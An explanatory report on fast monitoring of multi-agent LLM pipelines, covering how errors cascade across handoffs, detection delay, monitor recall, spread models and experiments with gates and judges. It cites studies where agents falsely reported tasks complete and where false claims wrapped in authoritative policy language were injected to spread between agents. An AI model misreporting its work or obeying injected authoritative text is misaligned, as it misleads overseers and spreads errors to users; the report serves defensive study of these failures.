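# Fast monitoring to stop failures spreading through multi-agent AI pipelines

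## What an agent pipeline is and how a monitor watches it

An agent pipeline is a set of AI agents linked so that the output of one becomes the input of another. Organisations use pipelines to split long jobs, such as preparing a report or processing an order, among agents with different instructions and tools. If one agent makes a mistake and nothing catches it, the next agent builds on it. A monitor is an automatic process that watches the agents as they work and can raise an alarm. Because agents pass work on within seconds, a monitor must be both fast and accurate, and these aims often conflict.

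*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as a system that interacts with an environment through observation and action, often in pursuit of a goal. The agents discussed here are built around a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Ordinary software around the model, called scaffolding, carries out the actions the model selects and feeds the results back to it. A typical agent drafts a plan, calls a tool such as a search engine, takes in the result and plans again. Each turn of this loop is a step. A run is one passage of a task through all the agents, and a trace is the log of a run.

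### Handoffs and dependency graphs

A handoff is the point at which one agent passes its output to the next. The output is usually a message or a file, and the receiving agent often sees little of the work behind it. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes a scheme that sorts handoff errors into four kinds: missing data, references that drift in meaning, corrupted content, and gaps in an agent's abilities.

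A dependency graph shows which agents rely on which. Each agent is a dot, and an arrow runs from it to every agent that uses its output. In a chain, the arrows form a single line. In a star, also known as a hub-and-spoke network, a central orchestrator gives out sub-tasks and collects the results, and the other agents exchange nothing directly. In a mesh, every agent can send to every other. The shape determines how many handoffs there are to watch. Four agents have 3 handoffs in a chain, 6 in a star (one out and one back for each agent other than the orchestrator) and 12 in a mesh. For ten agents, the counts are 9, 18 and 90.

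The pipeline's shape also limits where an error can spread. In a chain, an error can reach only later agents, so one made by the first agent can affect all the others. In a star, the orchestrator sits at the hub. Reid and colleagues observe that a poor decision by the orchestrator affects every agent around it, and that those agents generally cannot see enough of the task to notice. Many real pipelines are mixtures, with a chain that branches and joins again.

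### The running example

The example from here on is an invented pipeline of four agents that work in a chain to produce a report on a company's finances. The Researcher collects figures from the company's accounts, the Analyst calculates with them, the Writer turns the analysis into prose, and the Reviewer checks the draft and approves it. Each agent takes 20 seconds, so a run takes 80 seconds.

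The company had revenue of $50 million and costs of $40 million. The Researcher reports the costs as $30 million. The Analyst subtracts correctly and gets a profit of $20 million instead of $10 million, and a profit margin of 40% instead of 20%. The Writer opens the report by calling the company's margin excellent. The Reviewer compares the prose with the Analyst's table, finds that they agree, and approves the report.

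The worst result of this is an embarrassing report, unless somebody trades on it. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the agents also act. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as 105K. A procurement agent then places rush orders for materials, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books trucks and warehouses in three states, all before a manager notices.

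### Faults, cascades and failures

A fault is the first wrong output, tool result or action in a run, whether or not anyone notices it. In the example, the fault is the Researcher's $30 million figure. A cascade is the spread of a fault as later agents accept it and build on it, which they tend to do without question. Failure is judged at the end of the run. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) counts a run as failed when the system does not achieve its intended task objectives.

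A run can contain a fault, a cascade or a failure without the others. If the Reviewer had opened the accounts and corrected the figure, the run would have had a fault and a cascade but no failure. If the Reviewer had instead garbled a correct report in the last second, the run would have had a fault and a failure but no cascade. A failure can also occur when no agent is faulty. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous systems, notes, citing earlier safety research, that accidents can arise from interactions among controllers even when every component works as designed. A monitor that inspects agents one at a time would find nothing to flag in such a case.

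Many faults in agent pipelines are hard to catch because they are silent, meaning they raise no error message and produce plausible output. A conventional program that divides by zero stops and prints an error. The figure of $30 million, however, is in the right currency and of a believable size, so every piece of software downstream processes it just as it would have processed $40 million. Cemri and colleagues describe an unusable chess program, written by a team of agents, that compiled and got through the team's review phases although nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. In another case, from a study known as Agents of Chaos and cited in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), agents reported tasks as complete while the state of the underlying system contradicted them. For anyone monitoring only what agents write, such a report is worse than no report, because the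 evidence of the fault is in the system itself.

Confidence can increase as results pass along the pipeline. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline whose later stages committed to a confident probability without checking that the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. The final output gave the probability without the thin evidence behind it.

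Researchers usually use the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) for a wider view of what goes wrong. Cemri and colleagues built this taxonomy of 14 failure modes by closely reading about 150 traces, then applied it to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. The modes fall into three categories: system design issues (about 44% of the failures), misalignment between agents (32%) and inadequate verification of the result (24%).

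The traces came from models of 2024 and early 2025, so those percentages are out of date, but the categories are still used. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied them to newer models and found that incorrect verification distinguished failed runs from successful ones better than any other mode. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The Reviewer in the example failed this way, since it carried out its check but reached the wrong answer. MAST also misses some failure modes because the agents in its source systems shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists further modes that arise only when agents keep private information and answer to different people.

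### How OWASP defines cascading failures

Security engineers call this problem "Cascading Failures". It is item ASI08 in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released on 9 December 2025 by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software risks. More than 100 experts and practitioners contributed to the list (OWASP, 2025). *Agentic Security*, a presentation by the list's co-lead (Sotiropoulos, 2026), uses the release candidate's definition: "a single fault or malicious event propagates across interlinked agents", and the harm grows through their chained autonomous actions. The launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), describes false signals that cascade through automated pipelines with escalating impact.

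The definition covers only failures that spread, so a wrong figure that stays in the Researcher's notes would not count. It includes accidents as well as attacks, and the record of incidents supports including both. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 publicly disclosed events. In 92 of them a system failed with no adversary to trigger it, and 87 of those 92 did real harm to somebody. The registry is a selection of what became public, so it cannot show how often agents fail. But its comparison with InjecAgent, a suite of 1,054 test cases, does show a gap in testing, because all of InjecAgent's cases are attacks. A developer who tuned a monitor on such a suite would learn little about how the monitor responds when an agent accidentally misreads a cost figure.

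Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI08 with a team of cyber-defence agents. A detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for a coordinated attack. The downstream agents trust the alert and run their automated playbooks, shutting down services and isolating parts of the network, and the organisation suffers an outage with no attacker involved. A monitor's wrong verdict, like this false alarm, can start a cascade because other components act on it.

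### Observe, decide, act

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and then either halts execution or escalates to a person. This amounts to a three-stage loop that repeats at each step of the run. First, the monitor observes some part of the run, which may be a single message, a tool call or the whole trace so far. It then decides whether that part is healthy. If it finds a problem, the system must stop an agent, hold back an output, or pass the case to a slower and better judge.

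How much monitoring a pipeline needs depends on what its agents can do. Partnership on AI names the stakes of an action, whether anyone can reverse it, and how much freedom the agent's design allows, such as choosing its own tools or keeping memories between sessions. A draft report is easy to withdraw, but a bank transfer or a deleted record may be impossible to recover. Monitoring can also cost about as much as running the agents.

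For the financial report, imagine four monitors of very different speed, with a person doing the job of the last.

| Monitor | What it does with the cost figure | Time for one verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rule check | Ordinary code confirms that the figure is present, positive and in dollars | 1 millisecond |
| Small model | A small language model compares the figure with the passage the Researcher cited | 1 second |
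| Large judge | A large general language model, prompted to assess the step, reads the handoff and the accounts | 4 seconds |
| Person | An accountant opens the accounts and works through the figures | 15 minutes |

These times, like the 20 seconds for each agent, are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. The slowest monitor takes 900,000 times as long as the fastest. As specified here, the fastest monitor would let the wrong figure through, because $30 million is present, positive and in dollars.

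### Three ways to measure time

A monitor's verdict latency is the time it takes to compute one verdict. Developers like to quote this number because they can measure it on a test bench, but two other measures matter more for the pipeline. Detection delay is the time from a fault to the alarm it causes, and response time is the time from the fault to its containment, when it can spread no further. Late detection does more damage because other agents have already built on the fault by then.

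Suppose the Researcher writes down the wrong figure 15 seconds into the run, and the large judge examines each handoff while the next agent works. Suppose also that halting an agent and discarding its output takes 2 seconds.

| Clock | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The Researcher starts |
| 15 s | The Researcher writes $30 million: the fault |
| 20 s | Handoff; the Analyst starts, and so does the judge |
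| 24 s | The judge returns its verdict: the alarm |
| 26 s | The Analyst has stopped and its partial work is gone: containment |

The verdict latency is 4 seconds, the detection delay 9 and the response time 11. The extra 5 seconds in the detection delay passed before the judge had anything to read. In general,

*response time = detection delay + time taken to act on the alarm*,

and the detection delay contains both the wait before the monitor looks and the latency of the verdict that finally raises the alarm.

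That last condition can matter more than all the others. If the judge misses the figure at the first two handoffs and flags it only when the Writer finishes, at 60 seconds, the alarm comes at 64. The verdict latency is still 4 seconds, but the detection delay is now 49. If the accountant replaces the judge and starts at the first handoff, the verdict arrives at 920 seconds. Unless the agents wait for it, that is 14 minutes after the Reviewer has approved the report. Counting the delay in steps or tokens instead of seconds makes it easier to compare pipelines that run at different speeds.

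### Recall and false alarms

A fast verdict is useful only if it is usually right, and a monitor can be wrong by missing a fault or by flagging healthy work. Recall is the share of real faults it catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy steps, or of healthy runs, that it flags. Neither measure means much alone, because a monitor can reach perfect recall by flagging everything or avoid false alarms by flagging nothing. Detection delay also needs to be reported with recall, because it is averaged only over the faults the monitor caught.

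Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can be high even when a monitor misses many problems. Cemri and colleagues prompted OpenAI's o1 model to act as a judge and label their 1,642 traces, and they tested it against human experts. With worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy was 94%, but its recall was 77%, so it missed nearly a quarter of the problems the experts had marked. Accuracy was still high because most of the labels were negative. Of the judge's positive labels, 83% were right, and combining the three figures gives an estimate that only about 16% of the experts' labels were positive. A program that never flagged anything would therefore have been about 84% accurate. The same figures give the judge a false-alarm rate of around 3% of the negative labels.

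A monitor's false-alarm rate can be much higher per run than per step. If a monitor flags 2% of healthy steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run with *n* healthy steps is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. For the financial report, that is about 8% of healthy runs if the monitor checks each of the four agents once. For a pipeline of 100 steps it is 87%, so an operator who halted the agents at every alarm would stop most healthy runs.

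## How one agent's error spreads to the others

An error spreads when a second agent uses it as a premise. A language-model agent works from its context, a single stretch of text that contains its instructions, the documents it has retrieved and the messages it has received. Nothing in the context reliably distinguishes verified claims from another agent's unverified ones.

### From a wrong claim to apparent agreement

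In the financial report, the wrong cost figure of $30 million enters the Analyst's context at the first handoff, and the Analyst reuses it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output implies the claim, or if its conclusion would no longer hold with the claim removed from its context. The second case is harder to spot. If the Analyst passes on only a profit of $20 million, that profit still depends on the wrong cost figure, but a monitor searching the text for "$30 million" would find nothing.

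Later agents restate the error in new forms. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a pipeline with the same four roles as the running example, and they illustrate the process with Boeing's costs. The Researcher reports $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst turns this into a rise of 8.3%, and the Writer invents a cause for this false increase, supply chain disruptions. The Reviewer, which has no source documents, approves the report.

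Restatement can also weaken a correct claim. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a handoff could turn a precondition for an action into a caveat that the next agent acknowledged but disregarded.

By the end, four agents appear to support the figure, although only one looked at the accounts. Xie and colleagues call this a false consensus, which they define as when the share of agents holding the claim stays above a set threshold for several rounds.

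Errors took a similar path in real failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded hops between the origin of an error and its first visible symptom. Typically, an agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. In 90% of the failed runs from Magentic-One, a multi-agent system, the record contained evidence against the error that no agent used.

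An agent may adopt another agent's wrong answer even when its own evidence supports the right one. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a single handoff between agents in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. They collected 2,667 cases in which a model could answer a question correctly from its own evidence, then also showed it another agent's answer. The model switched from right to wrong in 11.1% of cases, and in 32% for the worst pairing of model and test. The other agent was right in many of these cases, so the rate for wrong messages alone must be higher than 11.1%. The researchers audited 82 of the switches and found that in 77 the model had copied the other agent's specific wrong answer.

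Simple remedies did little. Relabelling the message as unverified tool output made no measurable difference on the tests where Gong and colleagues tried it, and neither did an instruction to put the evidence first. The models often cited the correct evidence and still followed the wrong answer. Withholding all messages would be worse, because accuracy fell by 21 to 25 percentage points when the researchers removed correct messages.

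### A model of the spread

Xie and colleagues describe the process with a model that resembles those for epidemics. It follows one false claim through a group of agents, round by round. For each agent *i*, *sᵢ(t)* is the probability that the agent has adopted the claim by round *t*. Two numbers govern how this probability changes:

- β, the transmission probability, is the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to an agent that reads its output, in one round.
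- δ, the recovery rate, is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in one round, whether through forgetting, self-correction or an outside check.

The update from one round to the next is

*sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]*

where the product ∏ runs over every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. The first term covers agents that already held the claim and did not recover. The second covers new adoptions: the chance that agent *i* did not yet hold the claim, multiplied by the chance that at least one of its sources passes it on. Suppose β is 0.37 and an agent reads two others that both certainly hold the claim. The chance that neither passes it on is 0.63², or about 0.40, so the agent adopts the claim with probability 0.60. Repetition therefore makes adoption more likely, even when both sources copied the claim from the same place.

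The model also gives a condition for early growth. While few agents hold the claim, the expected number that do is multiplied each round by roughly 1 − δ + βρ(A). The claim therefore spreads at first if

*βρ(A) > δ*.

Here A is a table of who reads whom, with a 1 where one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. Its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly the connections multiply whatever passes through them. If every agent starts with the number 1, and each round its number becomes the sum of the previous numbers of the agents it reads, then ρ(A) is the average factor by which the total grows per round in the long run. In a mesh of five agents, each agent reads the other four, so every agent's number goes from 1 to 4 to 16 and ρ(A) is 4. In a star with a hub and four workers, ρ(A) is 2.

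In a chain it is 0. The first agent reads no other agent's output, so its number drops to 0 in the first round. The second agent's number drops to 0 in the next round, and so on down the chain. The growth condition therefore never holds in a chain, even if every agent passes on every error. The condition covers only errors that keep growing by circulating, which can't happen in a one-pass chain, but an error can still travel from one end to the other. Xie and colleagues fitted a β of 0.92 for a chain. If each agent runs once, an error made by the first of four agents survives all three handoffs with probability 0.92³, or 0.78. With ten agents and nine handoffs, the probability is 0.47.

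For a mesh of five fully connected agents, Xie and colleagues fitted a β of 0.37 and a δ of 0.025. The growth factor is then 0.975 + 4 × 0.37, or about 2.46, so the probability that an agent holds the claim more than doubles each round at first. If every agent starts with a 1% chance of holding it, the full equation gives 2.4% after one round, 5.8% after two, 14% after three, 29% after four and 55% after five. Growth then slows because few agents are left without the claim, and the probability levels off at about 97%. The claim spreads this fast because every agent receives four messages per round, even though each message is far less likely to pass it on than a message in the chain.

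### How far to trust the fitted numbers

Xie and colleagues got the values of β and δ from an artificial test. They gave one agent a random codeword and counted another agent as infected when its output contained the codeword. They ran 20 trials of five rounds for each arrangement of agents. Because a codeword is neither true nor false, a β of 0.92 measures how readily agents repeat a codeword, not how readily they believe a false statement about costs.

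Singh and Pawar's experiment is a more realistic comparison for the chain. They altered 346 figures in the Researcher's output, and with no checks in place, 60.7% of the wrong figures reached the final report. That equals a constant β of about 0.85 over three handoffs, slightly lower than 0.92. The wrong figure was present in 92% of cases after the Analyst and 66% after the Writer, so most of the errors that disappeared did so when the Writer turned the analysis into prose. Because the count relied on matching numbers, it would miss an error that survived only in words, such as a remark about "significant cost headwinds".

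Multiplying the same probability at every handoff is also a simplification. *Maat* (2026), which proposes contract-like checks between agents, notes that such calculations assume failures are independent, whereas real agents reuse what earlier agents wrote and can amplify an early defect.

When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to logs of deliberate attacks, β also varied between systems with the same basic shape. It was 0.985 for a chain built with LangChain and 0.593 for one built with MetaGPT, two software frameworks for linking agents. The false claim still reached the final output in about 95% of runs in both. In MetaGPT, later agents read all the earlier documents, not just the latest, so an error has several chances to spread.

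### Six frameworks and one planted error

Xie and colleagues tested how far an error spreads in six ready-made frameworks. In each system of three or four agents, they planted a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, then measured the share of agents that ended up relying on the notice.

| Framework | Shape | Agents infected at the end |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 89.2% |
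| MetaGPT | Chain | 100% |
| LangGraph | Star | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 100% |

The error spread one agent at a time in the chains, reached all the workers at once in a star after the hub adopted it, and reached every agent in the meshes within three steps. Including a reviewer agent did not reliably stop it.

In both stars, an error planted in the hub reached 100% infection, while one planted in a worker, or leaf, reached only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. A worker's error can reach the other workers only if the hub adopts it first, so a hub that ignores the error protects them. This is a strong reason to watch the hub's output most closely when the monitoring budget is limited.

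The 100% figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast for ordinary mistakes. Xie and colleagues put the notice into the first agent's system-level instructions, which a developer writes and which models learn to follow above almost everything else. The agent therefore received the error as an order from its operator, and doubting it would have meant disobeying. The experiment shows how a system spreads an error once one agent is firmly committed to it.

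The same researchers' attack experiments show that a false claim spreads more often when it appears authoritative. When they inserted the claim as a plain message, it reached the final output in 5% of runs or fewer for most combinations of framework and task. The main exception was MetaGPT on mathematics problems, at 46.7%. When they wrapped the claim in authoritative language, such as a reference to company policy, the rate rose to between 85% and 100% in five of the six frameworks. In the sixth, CrewAI, it was between 32% and 52%. These rates count infected final outputs, not infected agents, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table.

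An accidental error like the Researcher's $30 million probably falls between these cases. It carries no special authority, but the Analyst was waiting for that figure and has no other to compare it with, whereas an agent can ignore a stray message and carry on with its task. Singh and Pawar's survival rate of 60.7% is the better guide here, because they altered the Researcher's output and left the instructions alone. The comparison between hub and leaf is also more reliable than the 100% figures, since both seeds had the same privileged position.

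### When errors fade

In other experiments, errors shrank as they passed along a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 short chains on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, and wrote an improved version. The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored them from 0 to 1, with higher scores for weaker support. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last.

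When one agent passed on unsupported claims, the next agent corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, preserved 21.3% and amplified only 7.3%. It deleted most of the rest, which lowers the score without fixing anything. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, as agents also removed or distorted some correct details.

Part of the improvement comes from the design of the experiment. The reported averages for the main runs match exactly if GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. GPT-5.3 had the worst (highest) score of the three and LLaMA the best, so the fall along the chain could reflect a switch to better-scoring models. A further test with six different orders helps separate the effect of switching models from the effect of receiving other agents' drafts. GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 or 0.338 when it went last, compared with about 0.418 when it went first. Receiving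 drafts therefore seems to have lowered its score by around a fifth, whereas the fall in the main runs was more than a third.

These results are compatible with those of Xie and colleagues because the two teams measured different things. Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over all the claims in an answer, while Xie and colleagues followed one chosen claim. An answer can improve on average while its most plausible error survives. The topics also matter. Any large model's training data covers photosynthesis well enough for it to correct another agent's mistake, but doesn't include a private company's costs. So β is low when the receiving agent has its own grounds for doubt, and high when the previous agent is its only source.

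### Loops that check and loops that repeat

A system's structure can help its agents recover from errors. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 types of fault into three multi-agent systems and measured the share of normally solved tasks that each system could still solve. MetaGPT's agents worked in sequence, while Table-Critic used a loop in which a judging agent checked each answer and sent faulty ones back for revision. When the researchers corrupted a plan, MetaGPT's score fell as low as 44%, while Table-Critic's stayed above 89%. They report that iterative designs neutralised over 40% of the faults that made linear designs collapse.

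However, they tested each shape on a different task. MetaGPT wrote code, Table-Critic answered questions about tables, and the third system, Camel, shopped on a simulated website, so some of the gap may come from the tasks. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for an effect of shape, from a separate experiment with six systems and four tasks. Performance fell least, by 5.5%, in a hierarchy where one agent passed work to two others that could also exchange messages with each other, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures.

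This is compatible with the propagation model, in which loops raise ρ(A) and help an error grow, because a loop's effect depends on what it returns to the agents. If agents only reread one another's conclusions, each round exposes them to the error again, but if one of them checks the work against the source and returns a correction, the loop raises δ.

Jia and colleagues showed how easily a loop can lose this benefit. They instructed Table-Critic's judge to trust the other agent's output without checking it, and then introduced errors. With GPT-5 as the underlying model, the judge followed the instruction and the system's score dropped to 6%. With DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model that often ignored the instruction, the score was 71%. MetaGPT scored 0% under the same kind of instruction. A more capable model therefore doesn't stop errors from spreading if it is instructed to trust other agents.

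### Which quantity a monitor changes

A monitor can lower β, raise δ or do both, depending on when it acts, but an alarm changes neither unless someone acts on it. A gate lowers β by holding messages back until the monitor has checked them. If it catches a share *r* of the messages that carry the error, β falls to (1 − *r*)β. Correcting an agent after it has adopted the error raises δ.

In the chain with a β of 0.92, an error has a 78% chance of reaching the last agent. A gate with 75% recall at each of the three handoffs would lower β to 0.23 and that chance to about 1%, if each gate's chance of catching the error were independent of the others. That is optimistic, since a monitor that misses a claim once will probably miss it again. If the same quarter of errors gets past all three gates, about 19% of all errors still reach the last agent.

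In the five-agent mesh, neither the gate nor repair is likely to be enough on its own. The table is based on the fitted values and on two assumptions: the gate again has 75% recall, and repair corrects half of the affected agents each round.

| Protection | β | δ | Early growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.025 | × 2.5 |
| Repair only | 0.37 | 0.5 | × 2.0 |
| Gate only | 0.0925 | 0.025 | × 1.3 |
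| Gate and repair | 0.0925 | 0.5 | × 0.9 |

Only the combination of gate and repair makes the error shrink. A gate alone would need recall above 98%. Repair alone would fail even if it corrected every affected agent in every round, because each agent would already have passed the error to others, and the growth factor would still be 1.48. A gate that only slows the spread is still useful in a short run. The message-checking layer that Xie and colleagues built slowed the spread in this way, cutting the fitted β in one mesh from 0.26 to 0.05 without raising δ.

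A concurrent monitor, which runs while the agents carry on working, often finishes checking a message after the next agent has read it. It is then too late to lower β for that handoff, so the system has to rely on repair. Repair gets harder with time, as Xie and colleagues found that later corrections had more rounds of contaminated work to undo.

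## What a delay in detection costs

When the response to a fault is slow, more agents finish work that relies on it, and later agents restate it in forms that are harder to recognise. This contaminated work builds up step by step. An agent may also take an action that nobody can undo, in which case the harm happens all at once.

### How contaminated work builds up

Suppose that every agent takes *s* seconds and the fault occurs at the end of one agent's step, just before the handoff. In a chain, the next agent finishes *s* seconds later, the one after that 2*s* seconds later, and so on. If the response time is *R* seconds, then *n* further agents finish contaminated work before containment, where *n* is *R/s* rounded down. It is rounded down because an agent that is still working can stop and discard its partial output.

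In a branching pipeline, let the fan-out *b* be the number of agents that read each output. After *s* seconds, *b* agents have finished. Each hands its output to *b* more, so another *b*² finish after 2*s* seconds. The total at containment is

*b + b² + … + bⁿ*,

which is simply *n* in a chain, where *b* is 1. For agents that take 20 seconds each, as in the financial report, the formula gives these counts of contaminated outputs:

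| Response time | Chain (*b* = 1) | Branching (*b* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 0 | 0 |
| 20 s | 1 | 3 |
| 40 s | 2 | 12 |
| 60 s | 3 | 39 |

With a 4-second response, either pipeline loses only a little partial work. If the response takes 60 seconds, the Analyst, Writer and Reviewer all finish, completing the run, and in the branching pipeline the failure contaminates 39 outputs.

The count rises in jumps. Cutting the response time from 19 seconds to 1 prevents no finished outputs, while cutting it from 60 seconds to 59 prevents 27 in the branching pipeline. The count depends only on the ratio of *R* to *s*, so faster agents need a faster monitor. If each agent took 2 seconds instead of 20, a 4-second response would let through 2 outputs in the chain and 12 in the branching pipeline.

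These figures are upper limits, because the formula assumes that every agent accepts the fault and that the pipeline never runs out of agents. If each handoff had a 0.85 probability of passing on the fault, the expected counts after 60 seconds would be 2.2 and 25.6. A fault that occurs earlier in a step also does less damage for the same response time, because no other agent can build on it before the handoff.

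Xie and colleagues measured how errors build up in a team of agents with roles such as Architect and QA Engineer. They intervened at different steps in a run and counted the "polluted rounds", meaning the amount of erroneous context the agents had produced by then. The count was 1.0 when they intervened at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6.

Xie and colleagues interpret this as inertia, a growing resistance to correction. But their measure counts the bad context that existed before the intervention, not whether the intervention worked, so it would rise with delay even if the agents accepted every correction immediately. The target also changed, from the Architect at step 2 to the QA Engineer at step 4 and then back to the Architect. The result confirms that a delay leaves more bad context to correct, but not that each piece becomes harder to correct.

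### How a fault becomes harder to recognise

Anyone with the company's accounts can check the Researcher's $30 million figure in one look-up. Once the Writer has called the profit margin "excellent", a checker has to trace that word back through the margin and the profit to the costs.

Singh and Pawar measured this effect in their financial pipeline. They planted their 346 errors across 140 questions from FinanceBench, a collection of questions and answers about company filings. They shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. They then checked each agent's output with two detectors. One used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge, which had no source documents and could only flag claims that looked suspicious. The other was ordinary code that compared numbers with reference values.

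| Output checked | Judge | Numeric checker | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The judge's detection rate fell by 21.1 points over the four stages. More than half of that fall came when the Analyst turned raw figures into ratios and yearly changes. The Reviewer only edited the text, and detection hardly changed at that stage.

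A stronger judge catches more errors at first but has the same difficulty. Singh and Pawar tried other models on the Researcher's output, and the best, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, caught 87.0% of the errors. It caught 98% of the wrong percentages but only 86% of the wrong dollar amounts, because a cost that is off by an eighth still looks normal for a large company. They project that this model's detection rate would fall to 60–65% by the last stage, but they did not measure it.

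The table probably overstates how hard the errors are to detect. At every stage, Singh and Pawar divide by all 346 planted errors, including any that had already dropped out of the text. Many probably had, since Singh and Pawar later measured a survival rate of 60.7% with a different model. A judge cannot flag missing errors, so they account for an unknown part of the fall in detection.

Experiments with single agents also suggest a less regular pattern. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs by agents operating desktop computers. They identified the step that caused each failure, then restarted the runs from points up to 25 steps later. The agent that took over received the history but no warning.

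In these runs, a median of 17 steps passed between a mistake and the first explicit sign of it. In one case, an agent had to place a user's usual restaurant order. It failed to open the order history at step 3, and the error became explicit only at step 43, when the agent wrongly reported that it had finished.

Agents rarely recovered at any delay, but the recovery rate did not decline steadily as the delay grew. When GPT 5.5, the most successful agent, took over immediately after the error, it completed the task at least once in three attempts in 20.1% of cases. Its rate was 25.5% with a delay of 20 steps and 18.9% with a delay of 25. The rate for a weaker agent, EvoCUA-32B, dropped from 6.4% at the shortest delay to 2.3% at the longest.

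Between 20 and 25 steps after the error, GPT 5.5 recognised that something was wrong more often (21.0%, up from 16.2%) even though it completed fewer tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the same pattern. Hu and colleagues suggest that the symptoms of an error accumulate while the evidence of its cause disappears, since the agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots. The comparison is imperfect because the cases also changed, from 602 immediately after the error to 231 after 25 steps, and in those 231 the evidence surfaced late. Still, it separates noticing that a run has gone wrong, which a delay can make easier, from finding out where, which a delay can make harder. Singh and Pawar's detection rates combine the two.

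### Checking at each handoff or only at the end

Singh and Pawar tested whether earlier checks keep errors out of the report by rebuilding the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Flash and running three versions of it. The first had no checks, the second had a numeric check after the Reviewer, and the third had the same kind of check as a gate at each of the three handoffs. When a gate detected a wrong value, it marked the value and added an instruction for the next agent to use the correct one.

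| Result | No check | End check | Gate at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. Their experiment cannot show this, because the end check ran after the last agent had finished and nobody sent the report back for correction. The small difference between 60.7% and 58.4% is just variation between runs. The large difference between 58.4% and 16.2% comes from comparing gates that could change the report with an end check that could not.

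Most of the three gates' benefit seems to come from acting on the verdict while an agent can still use the correction, because their advantage in detection is much smaller than their advantage in survival. The numeric checker in the earlier experiment flagged 67.1% of the errors in the Reviewer's output, and the three gates together flagged 76.9%. That is a difference of about 10 points in detection, compared with 42 points in survival. The comparison is rough because the two pipelines used different models and slightly different tolerances.

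Xie and colleagues found similar evidence when they switched off blocking and rollback in their message-checking layer but left detection running. Only 3.1% of runs ended without the planted error in the final output, compared with 2.2% without protection. Detection used nearly five times as many tokens as an unprotected run and doubled the running time.

### What the gates knew and what they missed

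Singh and Pawar's gates may also have had information that a real monitor would lack. In the detection experiment, the numeric checker compared figures with FinanceBench's correct answers, the supporting passages from the filings, and the Researcher's output from before the errors were added. Singh and Pawar describe the gates as the same kind of numeric matcher, with a tolerance of 2% instead of 1%, and list no separate references for them. If the gates used the same references, they had the correct answers to check against. A company could give a gate its accounts, but it would never have an error-free copy of a faulty output.

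This helps explain why only one of the gates' 266 interventions rejected a correct value. It also makes the gates' misses more striking:

| Gate | Errors flagged, as a share of all 346 | Errors present before the gate | Flagged share of those present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to Analyst | 75.4% | 96.8% | 78% |
| Analyst to Writer | 51.7% | 70.2% | 74% |
| Writer to Reviewer | 10.7% | 24.6% | 44% |
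| Any gate | 76.9% | – | – |

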